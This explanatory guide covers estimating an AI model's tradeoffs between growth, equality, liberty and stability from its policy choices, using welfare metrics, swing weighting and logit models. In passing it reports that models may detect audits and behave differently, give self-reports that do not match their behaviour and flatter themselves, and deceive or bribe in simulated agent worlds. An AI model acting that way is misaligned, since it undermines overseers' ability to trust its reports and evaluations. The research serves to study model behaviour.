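# How to infer an AI model's value priorities from its tradeoffs between growth, equality, liberty and stability

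## What a tradeoff can show about values

An agent's value priorities are the importance it gives to each of its goals when it cannot fully achieve them all. Economists have long inferred people's priorities from what they buy and what they give up. Researchers now do the same for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because companies and governments have begun to use these models as AI agents, systems that act towards a goal with little supervision. An agent's instructions usually include several goals and rarely rank them. For example, a finance ministry might ask an agent to promote growth, limit inequality, protect civil liberties and keep the economy stable, without giving these goals weights. The goals conflict in ordinary cases, so the agent has to balance them in a way its instructions don't specify.

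Suppose the ministry's agent must choose between two policy packages that differ only in growth and inequality. Package A brings growth of 3.0% a year and a Gini coefficient of 0.36, and package B brings 2.0% and 0.30. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has an equal share, to 1, where one party has everything. It equals half the average gap between two members of the society, divided by the mean, and one Gini point means 0.01. Growth and the Gini are both welfare metrics, numbers that each measure one aspect of how a society is doing. The ministry's instruction doesn't make either package the right answer. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *EconEvals* about a manager who has to weigh efficiency against equality when assigning tasks to workers. Several answers can count as correct there, so the evaluation measures which way the agent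 leans.

### Decisions that people already delegate

Language models already negotiate for clients, gather the information used in lending decisions and advise households on saving, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) note in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A client cannot state her preferences for every decision in advance, so the model's default applies where she has stated none. Fish and colleagues add that JPMorgan Chase plans to use AI for its shareholder votes, and that Visa's chief executive has described agents that buy things for customers.

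*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift in government from AI systems that answer questions to systems that act, in administrations that hand out benefits and licences. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets in Spain and Germany. Researchers are exploring such models as aids for drafting alternative budget proposals.

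In spring 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to decide which National Endowment for the Humanities grants to eliminate. *What good AI in government actually looks like* (Noveck, 2026) reports that they typed a single prompt, "Does the following relate at all to D.E.I.?", and asked for a yes or no with a short reason. The model answered yes for a documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust. A judge later found the terminations unlawful, according to *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (ABC News, 2026). The case shows how little instruction a model may be given even when funding depends on its answers. But the prompt did not ask the model to weigh one goal against another, so the answers reveal little about its priorities.

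An auditor could read the rules in older decision software. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fair Like Us?* that a language model's judgments have no direct tie to any explicit fairness rule. Theory cannot simply supply one, they add, because no single definition of fairness can hold in every division of indivisible goods. An auditor therefore has to infer from the model's behaviour how it balances competing values.

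### Stated and revealed priorities

Economists distinguish a stated preference, which a person reports, from a revealed preference, which an observer infers from the person's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models: stated preferences are the principles a model gives in reply to general questions, and revealed preferences are the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. If the ministry asks its agent whether growth or equality matters more and the agent replies "equality", the agent gives up nothing by saying so, and the reply doesn't show how much growth it would trade for equality. An agent that would give up a tenth of a point of growth for a much more equal society could give that reply, and so could one that would give up all of it. Choosing package B does provide a figure, because the agent has accepted a full point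 less growth, at least on paper.

There is also evidence that the priorities models state differ from those their choices reveal. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI and asked two models 1,200 questions of the form "which is more important, this value or that one?". They then ranked the same values by how often each won when the models chose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, the stated and revealed rankings correlated at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models put privacy 14th when asked and first when choosing. The revealed rankings were also more consistent than the stated ones, with agreement scores of 0.762 against 0.550 for Claude and 0.692 against 0.629 for GPT-4o. This comparison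 is somewhat loose, because the stated scores measure agreement across five wordings of a question and the revealed scores measure agreement across five subject areas.

The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on the format of the questions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 models and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". When they allowed these answers only in the abstract questions and then dropped the neutral responses, the correlation for one large Llama model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed them in the dilemmas as well, many models declined to choose so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below. Part of the reported gap therefore comes from forcing models to choose when they have no settled answer. A model that must reply "A" or "B" will pick one even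 if it is indifferent, and that choice can be mistaken for a revealed preference.

Models also describe themselves poorly on matters other than values. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour across nine evaluations of conduct such as giving in to a user's pushback or lying under pressure. Predictions based on a description of the situation correlated with behaviour at 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", so they had no evident advantage in describing themselves. They did describe themselves more favourably than the generic agent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar failure for caution. Human raters and an automated judge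 largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' own reports correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. *AgentHabit* (2026) profiled 14 models on 23 aspects of how they carry out everyday tasks and found that self-reports partly matched observed habits.

Some self-reports do predict a model's choices. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rate their motivation for individual tasks and then, in separate sessions, pick one of two tasks and carry it out. The ratings predicted the picks, and when a model chose consistently, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. A question about a particular task is much closer to the eventual choice than a question about equality in general, which may explain why the answers were more predictive.

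A model's choices can also mislead us about its values. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people appealing for financial help. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the median model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed as well, which made the comparison harder to spot, equal splits fell to a median of 2%. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised an audit, though equal treatment is also correct when nothing relevant differs. Either way, anyone who saw only the first format would have overstated how evenly these models treat claimants. Package B also exists only as a description, and *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices between described outcomes did not reliably lead to greater effort on tasks. A choice between packages is therefore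 better evidence than a declaration but weaker than conduct with real consequences.

### How two choices bound a rate

The quantity to infer is the agent's tradeoff rate, which is how much of one metric it gives up for one more unit of another. Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. In the ministry's case, it is how many percentage points of growth the agent would give up to lower the Gini by one point. The table compares four other packages with A.

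| Package | Growth | Gini | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | 0.36 | |
| B | 2.0% | 0.30 | costs 1.0 point of growth for 6 Gini points, or 0.167 each |
| C | 1.5% | 0.32 | costs 1.5 points of growth for 4 Gini points, or 0.375 each |
| D | 2.2% | 0.33 | costs 0.8 points of growth for 3 Gini points, or 0.267 each |
| E | 3.2% | 0.29 | more growth and less inequality |

If the agent chooses B over A, it gives up 0.167 points of growth for each Gini point, so a Gini point must be worth at least that much growth to it. If it then chooses A over C, it declines to give up 0.375, so a Gini point is worth at most that much. These two choices put the value of a Gini point between 0.167 and 0.375 points of growth without any statistics. A choice between A and D would cut the range roughly in half.

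A welfare function, a formula that combines several metrics into one score, expresses the same reasoning. The simplest is growth minus *r* times the Gini in points, where *r* is the tradeoff rate. Package A then scores 3.0 − 36*r* and B scores 2.0 − 30*r*, so B scores higher exactly when *r* exceeds 1/6. With *r* at 0.25, the scores are −6.0 for A, −5.5 for B and −6.5 for C, which reproduces both choices. If the Gini were measured from 0 to 1 instead of in points, the same rate would be 25. This is one reason a weight has no meaning without its metric's unit and range.

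Other formulas give other rates. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to 12 smaller models and graded each allocator by (1 − Gini) × return on investment, where the Gini measures how unequally it spread the tasks. If growth replaces return on investment, the formula gives A a score of 1.92 and B 1.40. A Gini point is then worth only 0.047 points of growth in A's position and 0.029 in B's. An agent that chose B would lose marks for disagreeing with whoever chose the formula.

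The range of 0.167 to 0.375 holds only if the agent's rate is constant. An agent might care much more about the first few Gini points than about later ones. The two comparisons would then bound two different average rates, because they cover different parts of the scale. An agent might also have no rate and instead follow a rule such as "take the lowest Gini among packages with at least 2% growth", which also selects B over A and A over C. Offering a package with 1.9% growth and a Gini of 0.20 would distinguish this agent from one with a constant rate. The package gives up about 0.07 points of growth per Gini point, so an agent with any constant rate in the range would accept it, while an agent that follows the rule would refuse it.

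Some pairs of answers are not consistent with any rate. An agent that chose A over B and C over A would need a rate both below 0.167 and above 0.375. A varying rate would not explain these choices either, because they rank C above B, even though B has more growth and less inequality. Real models' answers to the same question also vary, so a single odd choice may be noise. Separating noise from preference requires statistical estimation.

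### Options that reveal nothing

Package E beats A on both metrics. Any agent that counts growth as good and inequality as bad will take E, whether its rate is 0.01 or 10, so we can't infer its priorities from the choice. The choice does test whether the agent has read the numbers. An agent that rejected E would have made a mistake or would be pursuing a goal that the packages leave out. Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between investments described by return and risk, and found that the models almost always rejected an option that was worse on both counts.

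Informative choices are between outcomes on the efficient frontier, where no metric can improve without another getting worse. Which packages are on the frontier depends on the other options. Among A, B and C, only A and B are on it, since B beats C outright. When the choice is just between A and C, both are on it, which is why that pairing could supply the upper bound. It is safer not to show the model B during that comparison, because Buchanan and Foster also found that adding a clearly inferior third option can change how strongly a model prefers one of the other two.

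A model's final scores may reflect its competence as well as its priorities. In the task-assignment study, Kimi-K2 scored 0.637 on fairness (1 − Gini) and 47.61 on efficiency, while Hunyuan-TurboS scored 0.446 and 69.46. Each did better on one measure, so the difference may well reflect priorities. GPT-5-High scored lower than either model on both measures, at 0.415 and 44.26. Shi and colleagues inferred a strong preference for productivity over equality in most of the models they tested, but a model that trails on both measures may just be bad at the task. Fish and colleagues measure competence separately for this reason.

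An analyst needs more than a range for one tradeoff rate to give a defensible account of a model's priorities. The analyst first chooses the metrics and words the question, then estimates weights from many choices and tests whether one set of weights fits them all. Repeated tasks, measures of inequality aversion, and tasks in which the model sets budgets or runs a simulated government add evidence from more complex settings. The analyst then compares the result with tests of political leaning and finally checks whether it predicts the model's other behavior.

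## Choosing the metrics and wording the question

The finance ministry's agent can only trade off what a policy package describes, so an analyst first has to turn growth, equality, liberty and stability into numbers. The table gives one workable set of metrics. Its last column shows the lowest and highest levels of each metric across the study's packages.

| Goal | Welfare metric | Range in the study |
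|---|---|---|
| Growth | average yearly growth in real income per head over ten years | 0% to 4% |
| Equality | Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Liberty | score for political rights and civil liberties, out of 100 | 60 to 90 |
| Stability | chance of serious unrest within five years | 2% to 22% |

### What each number leaves out

A growth rate measures the change in total income, regardless of who receives it, and omits unpaid work, health and environmental damage. The question also needs to state how long the growth lasts. An economy that grows by 3% a year for ten years ends up 34% larger, and one that grows by 2% ends up 22% larger. If a package offers "3% growth" without a period, the wording leaves open whether giving up a percentage point lowers national income by 1% (after one year) or 9% (after ten).

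Measures of inequality can give different results for the same societies. Take two societies of five people, one with incomes of 10, 20, 20, 20 and 30 and the other with 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30. The gap between the highest and lowest income is 20 in both, but the Gini coefficients are 0.16 and 0.24, because the gap doesn't depend on the incomes in between. Doubling every income would double the gap and leave the Gini unchanged. An agent whose choices favor a smaller gap could therefore look indifferent to inequality in a study that reports only the Gini.

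The same problem affects measures of fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared how models and people divide resources. The models often chose envy-free divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share, but rarely chose equitable ones, in which everyone gets the same value from their share. Researchers would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether these models are fair if one tested only for envy and another only for equal payoffs. Equitable divisions were also harder to reach, because in all but one test case they could not also be efficient.

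An analyst also has to decide whose income counts. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated worlds of ten AI agents each for 15 days, then calculated the Gini of the surviving agents' credits. Under that rule, three agents with 0, 10 and 10 credits have a Gini of 0.33, which drops to 0 if the poorest agent dies.

Liberty has no natural unit, so an analyst usually uses expert ratings. Freedom House rates countries' political rights and civil liberties and publishes a total out of 100. The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, combines many experts' judgments into indices, most of which run from 0 to 1. A single total doesn't show which freedom the agent is giving up. A five-point drop in the Freedom House total could mean censored newspapers or restrictions on protest, and an agent might accept one but refuse the other.

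Some ratings also barely change over time. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had models score the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, and compared the scores with V-Dem's. For civil society, the rank correlation was 0.89 in China and −0.10 in the United States. Songhori attributes the low American correlation to V-Dem's rating, which is high and nearly flat over the whole period, leaving almost no variation to correlate with. Packages built on such a rating would hardly differ in liberty, so an agent could sensibly ignore it.

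Stability can mean steadiness over time or the absence of disorder. An economy whose growth alternates between 6% and −2% has the same average growth as one that grows by 2% every year, but its standard deviation is 4 points instead of 0. By that measure, an economy that shrinks by 2% every year is also perfectly stable. The risk of unrest is closer to what a ministry worries about, but an agent's choices about it also depend on its attitude to risk. An agent that gives up a lot of growth to cut the risk from 10% to 5% may think unrest is very bad, or it may just dislike risk.

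Counts of disorder can also make a world look stable when all its agents have died. Akkil and colleagues counted the punches, thefts and arson attacks that agents carried out in the simulated worlds. The world run by GPT-5-mini had very few, yet all ten of its agents died. In the Gemini 3 Flash world all ten survived, but crimes accumulated until the last day. The GPT-5-mini world therefore looks more stable by crime count, while the Gemini world does better on survival. Neither measure captures deception or bribery, which the researchers had to track separately.

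### Rules for combining metrics

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a set of methods for comparing options that serve several objectives. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of it in 1976, according to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 UK government manual. Practitioners use it to help people form coherent preferences, whereas here the analyst wants to infer preferences that a model may already have. Its rules for choosing metrics apply to both tasks.

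One rule is to avoid double counting, which gives an effect too much weight. If the ministry's packages listed growth, the Gini and the income share of the richest tenth, a formula with equal weights would give inequality two thirds of the total. But correlation between two metrics is not enough reason to drop one. The manual's suggested test, which works equally well on an agent, is to offer two packages that differ only in the doubtful metric. If the agent prefers one of them, the metric measures something that the others don't.

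A list of categories can distort the result in a similar way. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* divided social spending into 72 sub-categories, including five for pensions and seven for housing. A model that spread the money evenly over the list would give pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%, whereas European governments spend roughly 40–45% and 1–3% on them. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9% in Spain and 8.0% in Germany, close to the even split, so its low share for pensions may partly reflect how the list was divided. The list didn't determine every answer, since Claude gave pensions 25.6% in Spain.

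Adding up weighted scores also requires preferential independence, which means that the agent can rank the levels of each metric without knowing the levels of the others. *The Narrow Corridor*, the book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that Songhori set out to map, describes a case where this fails. They argue that liberty depends on a balance of power between the state and society. A stronger state then helps liberty where society is strong and threatens it where society is weak, so no fixed weight on state power can be right.

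The manual offers several remedies. An analyst can merge the two dependent metrics into one, such as a single liberty score, or set a minimum level and exclude every package below it. If neither works, the analyst can multiply the scores instead of adding them. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) multiplies scores for cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness. In a plain product, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.15, although their average is 0.73, so more cooperation can't make up for a collapse in autonomy.

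Newer British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), requires that no criterion directly influence performance on another. The 2009 manual allows such links as long as preferences stay independent. For example, a stylish interior makes a car more expensive, but buyers can still judge interior and price separately. The looser rule suits welfare metrics better because growth, inequality and unrest affect one another in any real economy, so the stricter rule would leave almost nothing to compare.

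### Why importance needs a range

If an agent answers "equality" or calls growth and equality "equally important", we still don't know its tradeoff rate, because importance depends on how much of each metric is at stake. According to the manual, a car buyer may call price very important and still ignore it when the shortlisted cars differ by only £200. Similarly, according to the 2024 guidance, safety deserves a low weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

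A question about the tradeoff itself, which Keeney (2002) calls a "value trade-off" in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, has a definite answer. Swing weighting is a procedure for asking it. The agent imagines a country at the worst level on all four metrics: no growth, a Gini of 0.45, a liberty score of 60 and a 22% risk of unrest. It picks the metric it would most like to move from worst to best and gives that swing 100 points. It then rates the other swings relative to this one. If growth and equality both get 100, stability 60 and liberty 40, dividing each by the total of 300 gives weights of 0.33, 0.33, 0.20 and 0.13.

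These weights depend on the ranges of the metrics as well as on the agent's values. Suppose growth and equality are the only metrics, and one Gini point is always worth 0.2 percentage points of growth to the agent. If the packages cover 20 Gini points and growth from 0% to 4%, the full swing in each metric is worth 4 percentage points of growth, so the weights are equal. If the packages cover only 10 Gini points and the growth range stays the same, the swing in equality is worth 2 percentage points of growth. Growth's weight then rises to 4/6 and equality's falls to 2/6.

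| Growth range | Gini range | Weight on growth | Weight on equality | Growth given up per Gini point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 4% | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0% to 4% | 10 points | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| 0% to 2% | 20 points | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.2 |

One study of this agent could report that it is balanced, another that it favours growth and a third that it favours equality. The tradeoff rate in the last column avoids this mistake. It is calculated by dividing each weight by its metric's range, then dividing the result for equality by the result for growth. In the second row that is (0.33 ÷ 10) ÷ (0.67 ÷ 4), or 0.2. A study should report this rate, or at least print the ranges beside the weights so that readers can calculate it.

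People don't adjust their weights enough when ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found under-adjustment with both methods they tested. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results on an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. In one set of experiments, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12, swing weighting 0.62 and explicit tradeoffs between 0.63 and 0.78. People take better account of the range the more a method forces them to compare one gain with another.

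Monat also shows how badly a decision can go wrong when a narrow range is stretched over a full scale. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and chooses between three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If those prices are spread from 0 to 10, the cheapest car gets a final score of 7.0 and the next one 4.1, although the cheapest is no better than either rival on fuel economy, performance or style. Monat recommends setting the ends of each scale at what the buyer considers very good and very bad in general, and keeping the ordinary importance weights. For the ministry's agent, that would mean fixing the ranges in advance and stating them in the question. The experiments tested people, so an analyst should still check a model by offering it the same tradeoffs over two ranges.

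### Weights hidden in a composite index

Some studies avoid choosing weights by using an existing index, but every index has tradeoff rates built in. The best-known dispute over these rates concerns the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, education and income per head. In 2010 the programme replaced the ordinary average of the three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This made it harder for a country to offset a very low score on one dimension with high scores on the others.

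Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what the new formula implies about the value of life. The index uses the logarithm of income, so the income that offsets the loss of one year of life expectancy is approximately

*y* × ln(*y* / *y*₀) ÷ (*L* − *L*₀),

where *y* is income per head, *L* is life expectancy, and *y*₀ and *L*₀ are the lowest values on the index's scales. As income falls towards *y*₀, the logarithm approaches zero and the value of a year of life almost disappears. Ravallion put it at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and at about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would count as progress in human development.

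Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, had already answered critics who drew on Ravallion's work. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), he argued that the index measures people's capabilities and is not a welfare function. On this view, the rates show only how much income adds to capabilities in each country, and reading them as the value of a life is a mistake. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion replied that the programme had changed the formula because it disliked the old tradeoffs, so it could not reasonably call the new ones irrelevant.

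Ravallion is right that the rates exist whatever the index is for. An agent told to raise the index would accept the 52-cent rate. Rodríguez's distinction still matters for interpreting that choice, because it would reflect the formula and might not reflect what the agent or the index's designers think a year of life is worth. Replacing the formula isn't straightforward. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the alternative Ravallion favoured has more sensible tradeoffs, but the official index ranks countries more sensibly.

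A recent AI study has the same problem on a smaller scale. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, searched for rules that would help six AI agents gather resources and survive together. They judged each set of rules by a Societal Stability Score:

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, with negative totals set to 0.

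Survival affects the score least, although its weight is the second largest and each part is scaled from 0 to 1. The simulation eliminates four of the six agents whatever they do, so survival can't exceed one third and adds at most 0.1 to the score. Adjusted for how much each part can actually vary, the weights are 0.625 for productivity, 0.25 for conflict and 0.125 for survival.

Rules telling agents to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and the best evolved rules scored 0.556. Both sets led to no conflict and the same survival rate, so the whole improvement came from productivity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients favour productivity, but a reader who sees only the score's name would think the evolved society was more stable. A set of rules that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote to put survival first scored 0.332. That doesn't show that Claude cares little about stability,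 because survival adds little to the score.

Keeping the metrics separate avoids these hidden rates, but it doesn't remove the designer's judgment. Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators without adding them up, but they call a world's voting healthy when 55–85% of votes favour the proposals. In the Claude world, 98% of votes were in favour, which they class as rubber-stamping. Someone who valued consensus more could read the same figure as a success.

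### Wording the instruction

The instruction can give the model a priority, just as the choice of index can. A reasonable first instruction for the ministry's agent would be: "Choose the package you think is better for the country. Each package lists growth, income inequality, a liberty score and the risk of unrest. The government has not ranked these goals." The analyst can then change one feature of the instruction at a time and see whether the agent's choices change.

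In principle, the choice of which goals to name in the instruction makes the largest difference. In *Economic World Model* (2026), policy agents set taxes and pensions to raise GDP. If inequality grows under such an agent, it is following its instructions, and the result is better evidence of its competence than of its values. Fish and colleagues told their agent both to maximise a company's revenue and to minimise differences in workers' pay, with no guidance on how to balance them. The agent's choices can show how it balances the two goals, but not whether it would have considered pay differences unprompted, because the instruction named them.

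An instruction that names no goals, such as "govern the country well", can show which goals the agent brings up on its own. If the agent doesn't mention liberty, though, the reason is unclear, because it may have overlooked liberty or assumed that nothing threatened it. Also testing a version that names the goals makes it possible to measure separately how the agent balances them when told to consider them.

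The answer format can also suggest a balance. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) has an agent develop a budget that divides 100% among four listed priorities, whose weights are not given. An even split of 25% each is an easy answer, and an agent might give it because it values the four equally or because it has no view. The agent first hears from representatives of the public, governments and companies, so its budget may partly reflect their arguments. An agent may also treat the first priority listed as the main one, so the analyst should randomize the order. A later section covers how much order changes models' choices.

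Most studies also give the model a role. Every run in the Spanish and German budget study began with "You are a public policy expert", so the results can't separate the model's own leaning from its idea of how such an expert would spend the money. Fish and colleagues' agent assigns work on behalf of a company, which may make revenue seem like the main purpose of the job. Repeating the task with the model as a union representative, as a civil servant and with no role would show how much the result depends on the role.

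Background facts can have a similar influence. The Spanish prompt mentioned a housing crisis, and the German one mentioned housing shortages in large cities. On average, the models gave housing about four times its actual share of spending. The prompts may have raised that figure, but both also mentioned an ageing population, and the models still gave pensions only about a third of their usual share. The study had no version without these descriptions, so it can't show how much they mattered.

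In longer tasks, the agent also learns from the numbers it sees after each decision. *TaxAgent* (2025) asks a model to set tax rates with productivity and equality as its goals, then gives it updated economic figures before the next round. An agent that sees growth every round but inequality only at the end can correct a fall in growth sooner, so its record will look like a preference for growth. If the feedback leaves out unrest, the agent can't respond to it even if it values stability. The analyst should report every metric at the same interval, then repeat the task with one metric hidden to see whether the agent's policies depend on its goals or on which figures it sees.

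## Estimating weights from choices between policy packages

Two choices can bound a tradeoff rate when the packages differ on two metrics and the agent answers consistently. The ministry's packages now differ on four metrics, and AI models don't always answer consistently. The analyst therefore asks hundreds of questions, varying the metrics independently across packages, showing every pair in both orders and repeating each question. A discrete-choice model fitted to the answers estimates a weight for each metric while allowing for random error. Dividing one metric's weight by another's gives the tradeoff rate between them, which the analyst reports with an uncertainty interval.

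### From utilities to probabilities

Discrete-choice models usually assume random utility. Each package has a systematic utility, which depends on its metrics, and a random error, which differs from one choice to the next. The agent picks the package with the higher sum. When the subject is a person, the error stands for everything the analyst can't observe, such as mood or attention. If the errors are independent and follow a skewed bell curve known as the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the gap between their systematic utilities, *V*(A) and *V*(B):

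P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

Under the logit formula, A has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two packages have equal utility, a 73% chance when its utility is higher by 1, and a 95% chance when it is higher by 3.

Suppose the analyst fits this model to the ministry's agent and finds coefficients of 0.8 per point of growth, 0.16 per Gini point removed, 0.05 per liberty point and −0.3 per percentage point of unrest risk. The agent now faces a new pair of packages.

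| Metric | Package A | Package B | Coefficient | Effect on A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 3% | 2% | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| Gini, in points | 38 | 32 | −0.16 | −0.96 |
| Liberty score | 80 | 70 | 0.05 | +0.50 |
| Risk of unrest | 6% | 2% | −0.3 | −1.20 |
| Total | | | | −0.86 |

A is better on growth and liberty, but B's advantages in equality and stability count for more. A's utility is 0.86 lower than B's, which gives A a 30% chance of being chosen.

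The analyst gets tradeoff rates by dividing each coefficient by the growth coefficient. Removing one Gini point is worth 0.16 ÷ 0.8 = 0.2 points of growth to this agent. An extra liberty point is worth 0.0625 points of growth, and cutting the risk of unrest by one percentage point is worth 0.375. Package A would need another 0.86 ÷ 0.8 = 1.075 points of growth for the agent to become indifferent.

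The coefficients reflect both the agent's priorities and its consistency. If all four were half as large, the gap would shrink to −0.43 and the chance of choosing A would rise to 39%, but every tradeoff rate would stay the same. The agent would have the same priorities but follow them less reliably. Comparing raw coefficients between models is therefore misleading.

To see which goal the agent puts first, the analyst also needs the ranges from the previous section. Going from the worst to the best level adds 3.2 units of utility for growth (0.8 × 4), 3.2 for equality, 1.5 for liberty and 6.0 for stability. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.23, 0.23, 0.11 and 0.43, so the agent puts stability first over these ranges.

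### Designing the choices

The metrics have to vary independently. If every extra point of growth came with two extra Gini points, the analyst could estimate their combined effect but not the effect of each. With five levels of each metric, there are 625 possible packages and 195,000 pairs, so the analyst has to select some of the pairs, most simply at random. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, described 480 hotel rooms, one for every combination of seven attributes, and paired them at random into 240 choices.

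A more efficient method is to select the pairs that are most informative about the coefficients. In their study of investments described by return and risk, Buchanan and Foster started with 13,596 usable pairs and removed those in which one option was better on both. An algorithm then built what statisticians call a D-optimal design by repeatedly adding the pair that most increased the joint precision of the estimates. The final sets had 680 pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and 400 for closed models.

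Each pair should appear in both orders, because many models tend to choose the option in a particular position or with a particular label. Suppose the ministry's agent adds 1.0 to the utility of whichever package comes first. With A first, A's deficit of 0.86 becomes a lead of 0.14, and the agent picks A 53% of the time. With B first, the deficit grows to 1.86, and the agent picks A 13% of the time. An analyst who always listed A first would wrongly conclude that the agent slightly prefers A.

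Buchanan and Foster correct for this by averaging the utility gaps from the two orders. The average of 0.14 and −1.86 is −0.86, the true gap. Averaging the percentages instead gives 33%, which is close to the correct 30%, but this shortcut fails when the bias is strong. If the first position were worth 6 instead of 1, the agent would almost always pick the first package. The averaged percentage would be about 50%, so the agent would look indifferent even though it still prefers B.

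Repeating each question separates a firm preference from a weak one. If asked once, an agent with a 30% chance of choosing A will usually answer "B", and so will an agent with a 1% chance. Estimating the 30% from twenty answers gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and a hundred answers reduce it to about 5. Each repeat needs a fresh session so that the agent can't see its earlier answers.

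### Fitting the model and reporting intervals

The usual fitting method is maximum likelihood, which finds the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. Each coefficient has a standard error, and the error in a tradeoff rate combines the errors of two coefficients. Suppose the standard errors are 0.08 for growth and 0.02 for the Gini, which are 10% and 12.5% of their coefficients. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the rate has a relative error of √(0.10² + 0.125²), or 16%. The agent's estimated value for a Gini point is then 0.2 points of growth, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.26.

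This approximation, known as the delta method, is unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. An agent that hardly responds to growth would appear to value everything else at enormous amounts of growth. The analyst should then express the rates in units of a metric that clearly affects the agent's choices.

Weights can't be estimated for an agent that always picks the package with higher growth, because larger coefficients always fit its choices better. Reusens and colleagues ran into this problem when they told Gemini 3.1 Pro that it was booking for a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. It took the cheaper room every time, so they reported that rule instead of weights. Smaller models failed for other reasons. Some picked the first room regardless of its attributes, and some had a positive coefficient on price, as if they preferred to pay more.

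The logit formula also gives large mistakes almost no probability, so a few careless answers can distort the coefficients. One remedy is to add a lapse rate, the share of questions that the agent answers at random. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences and lapses together across fifteen choice tests. With a lapse rate of 10%, the ministry's agent would choose A 32% of the time instead of 30%, and would choose a plainly inferior package at least 5% of the time.

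A second estimate from a different kind of question is a useful check on the rates. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the dollar value of individual flights, apartments and hotels. It also asked what price change would make the user indifferent between two offers. That change should equal the difference between the two offers' dollar values, but the answers were persistently inconsistent. If the ministry's agent showed the same pattern, its rate of 0.2 would describe how it answers choice questions but might not apply to other formats.

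### Reading utilities from token scores

The random-utility formula describes how a language model actually generates text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, divides the scores by a setting called temperature, exponentiates them and scales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws the next token according to these probabilities. Buchanan and Foster show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a logit model in which the token scores are the systematic utilities and the temperature sets the size of the random error.

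Suppose the ministry's agent can answer only "A" or "B", and its scores for these two tokens are 11.20 and 12.06. The gap is −0.86, so the agent picks A 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 15% at 0.5 and 39% at 2. The temperature changes how often the agent departs from its preferred option, but not the scores.

An analyst has to estimate people's utilities from many choices, but can read the two scores directly from an open-weight model. One run of the model per question replaces hundreds of sampled answers, and an ordinary regression of the score gaps on the differences in metrics gives the coefficients. Analysts generally can't see the scores of closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, so Buchanan and Foster asked these models each question repeatedly and fitted the logit model to the answers, as they would with human subjects.

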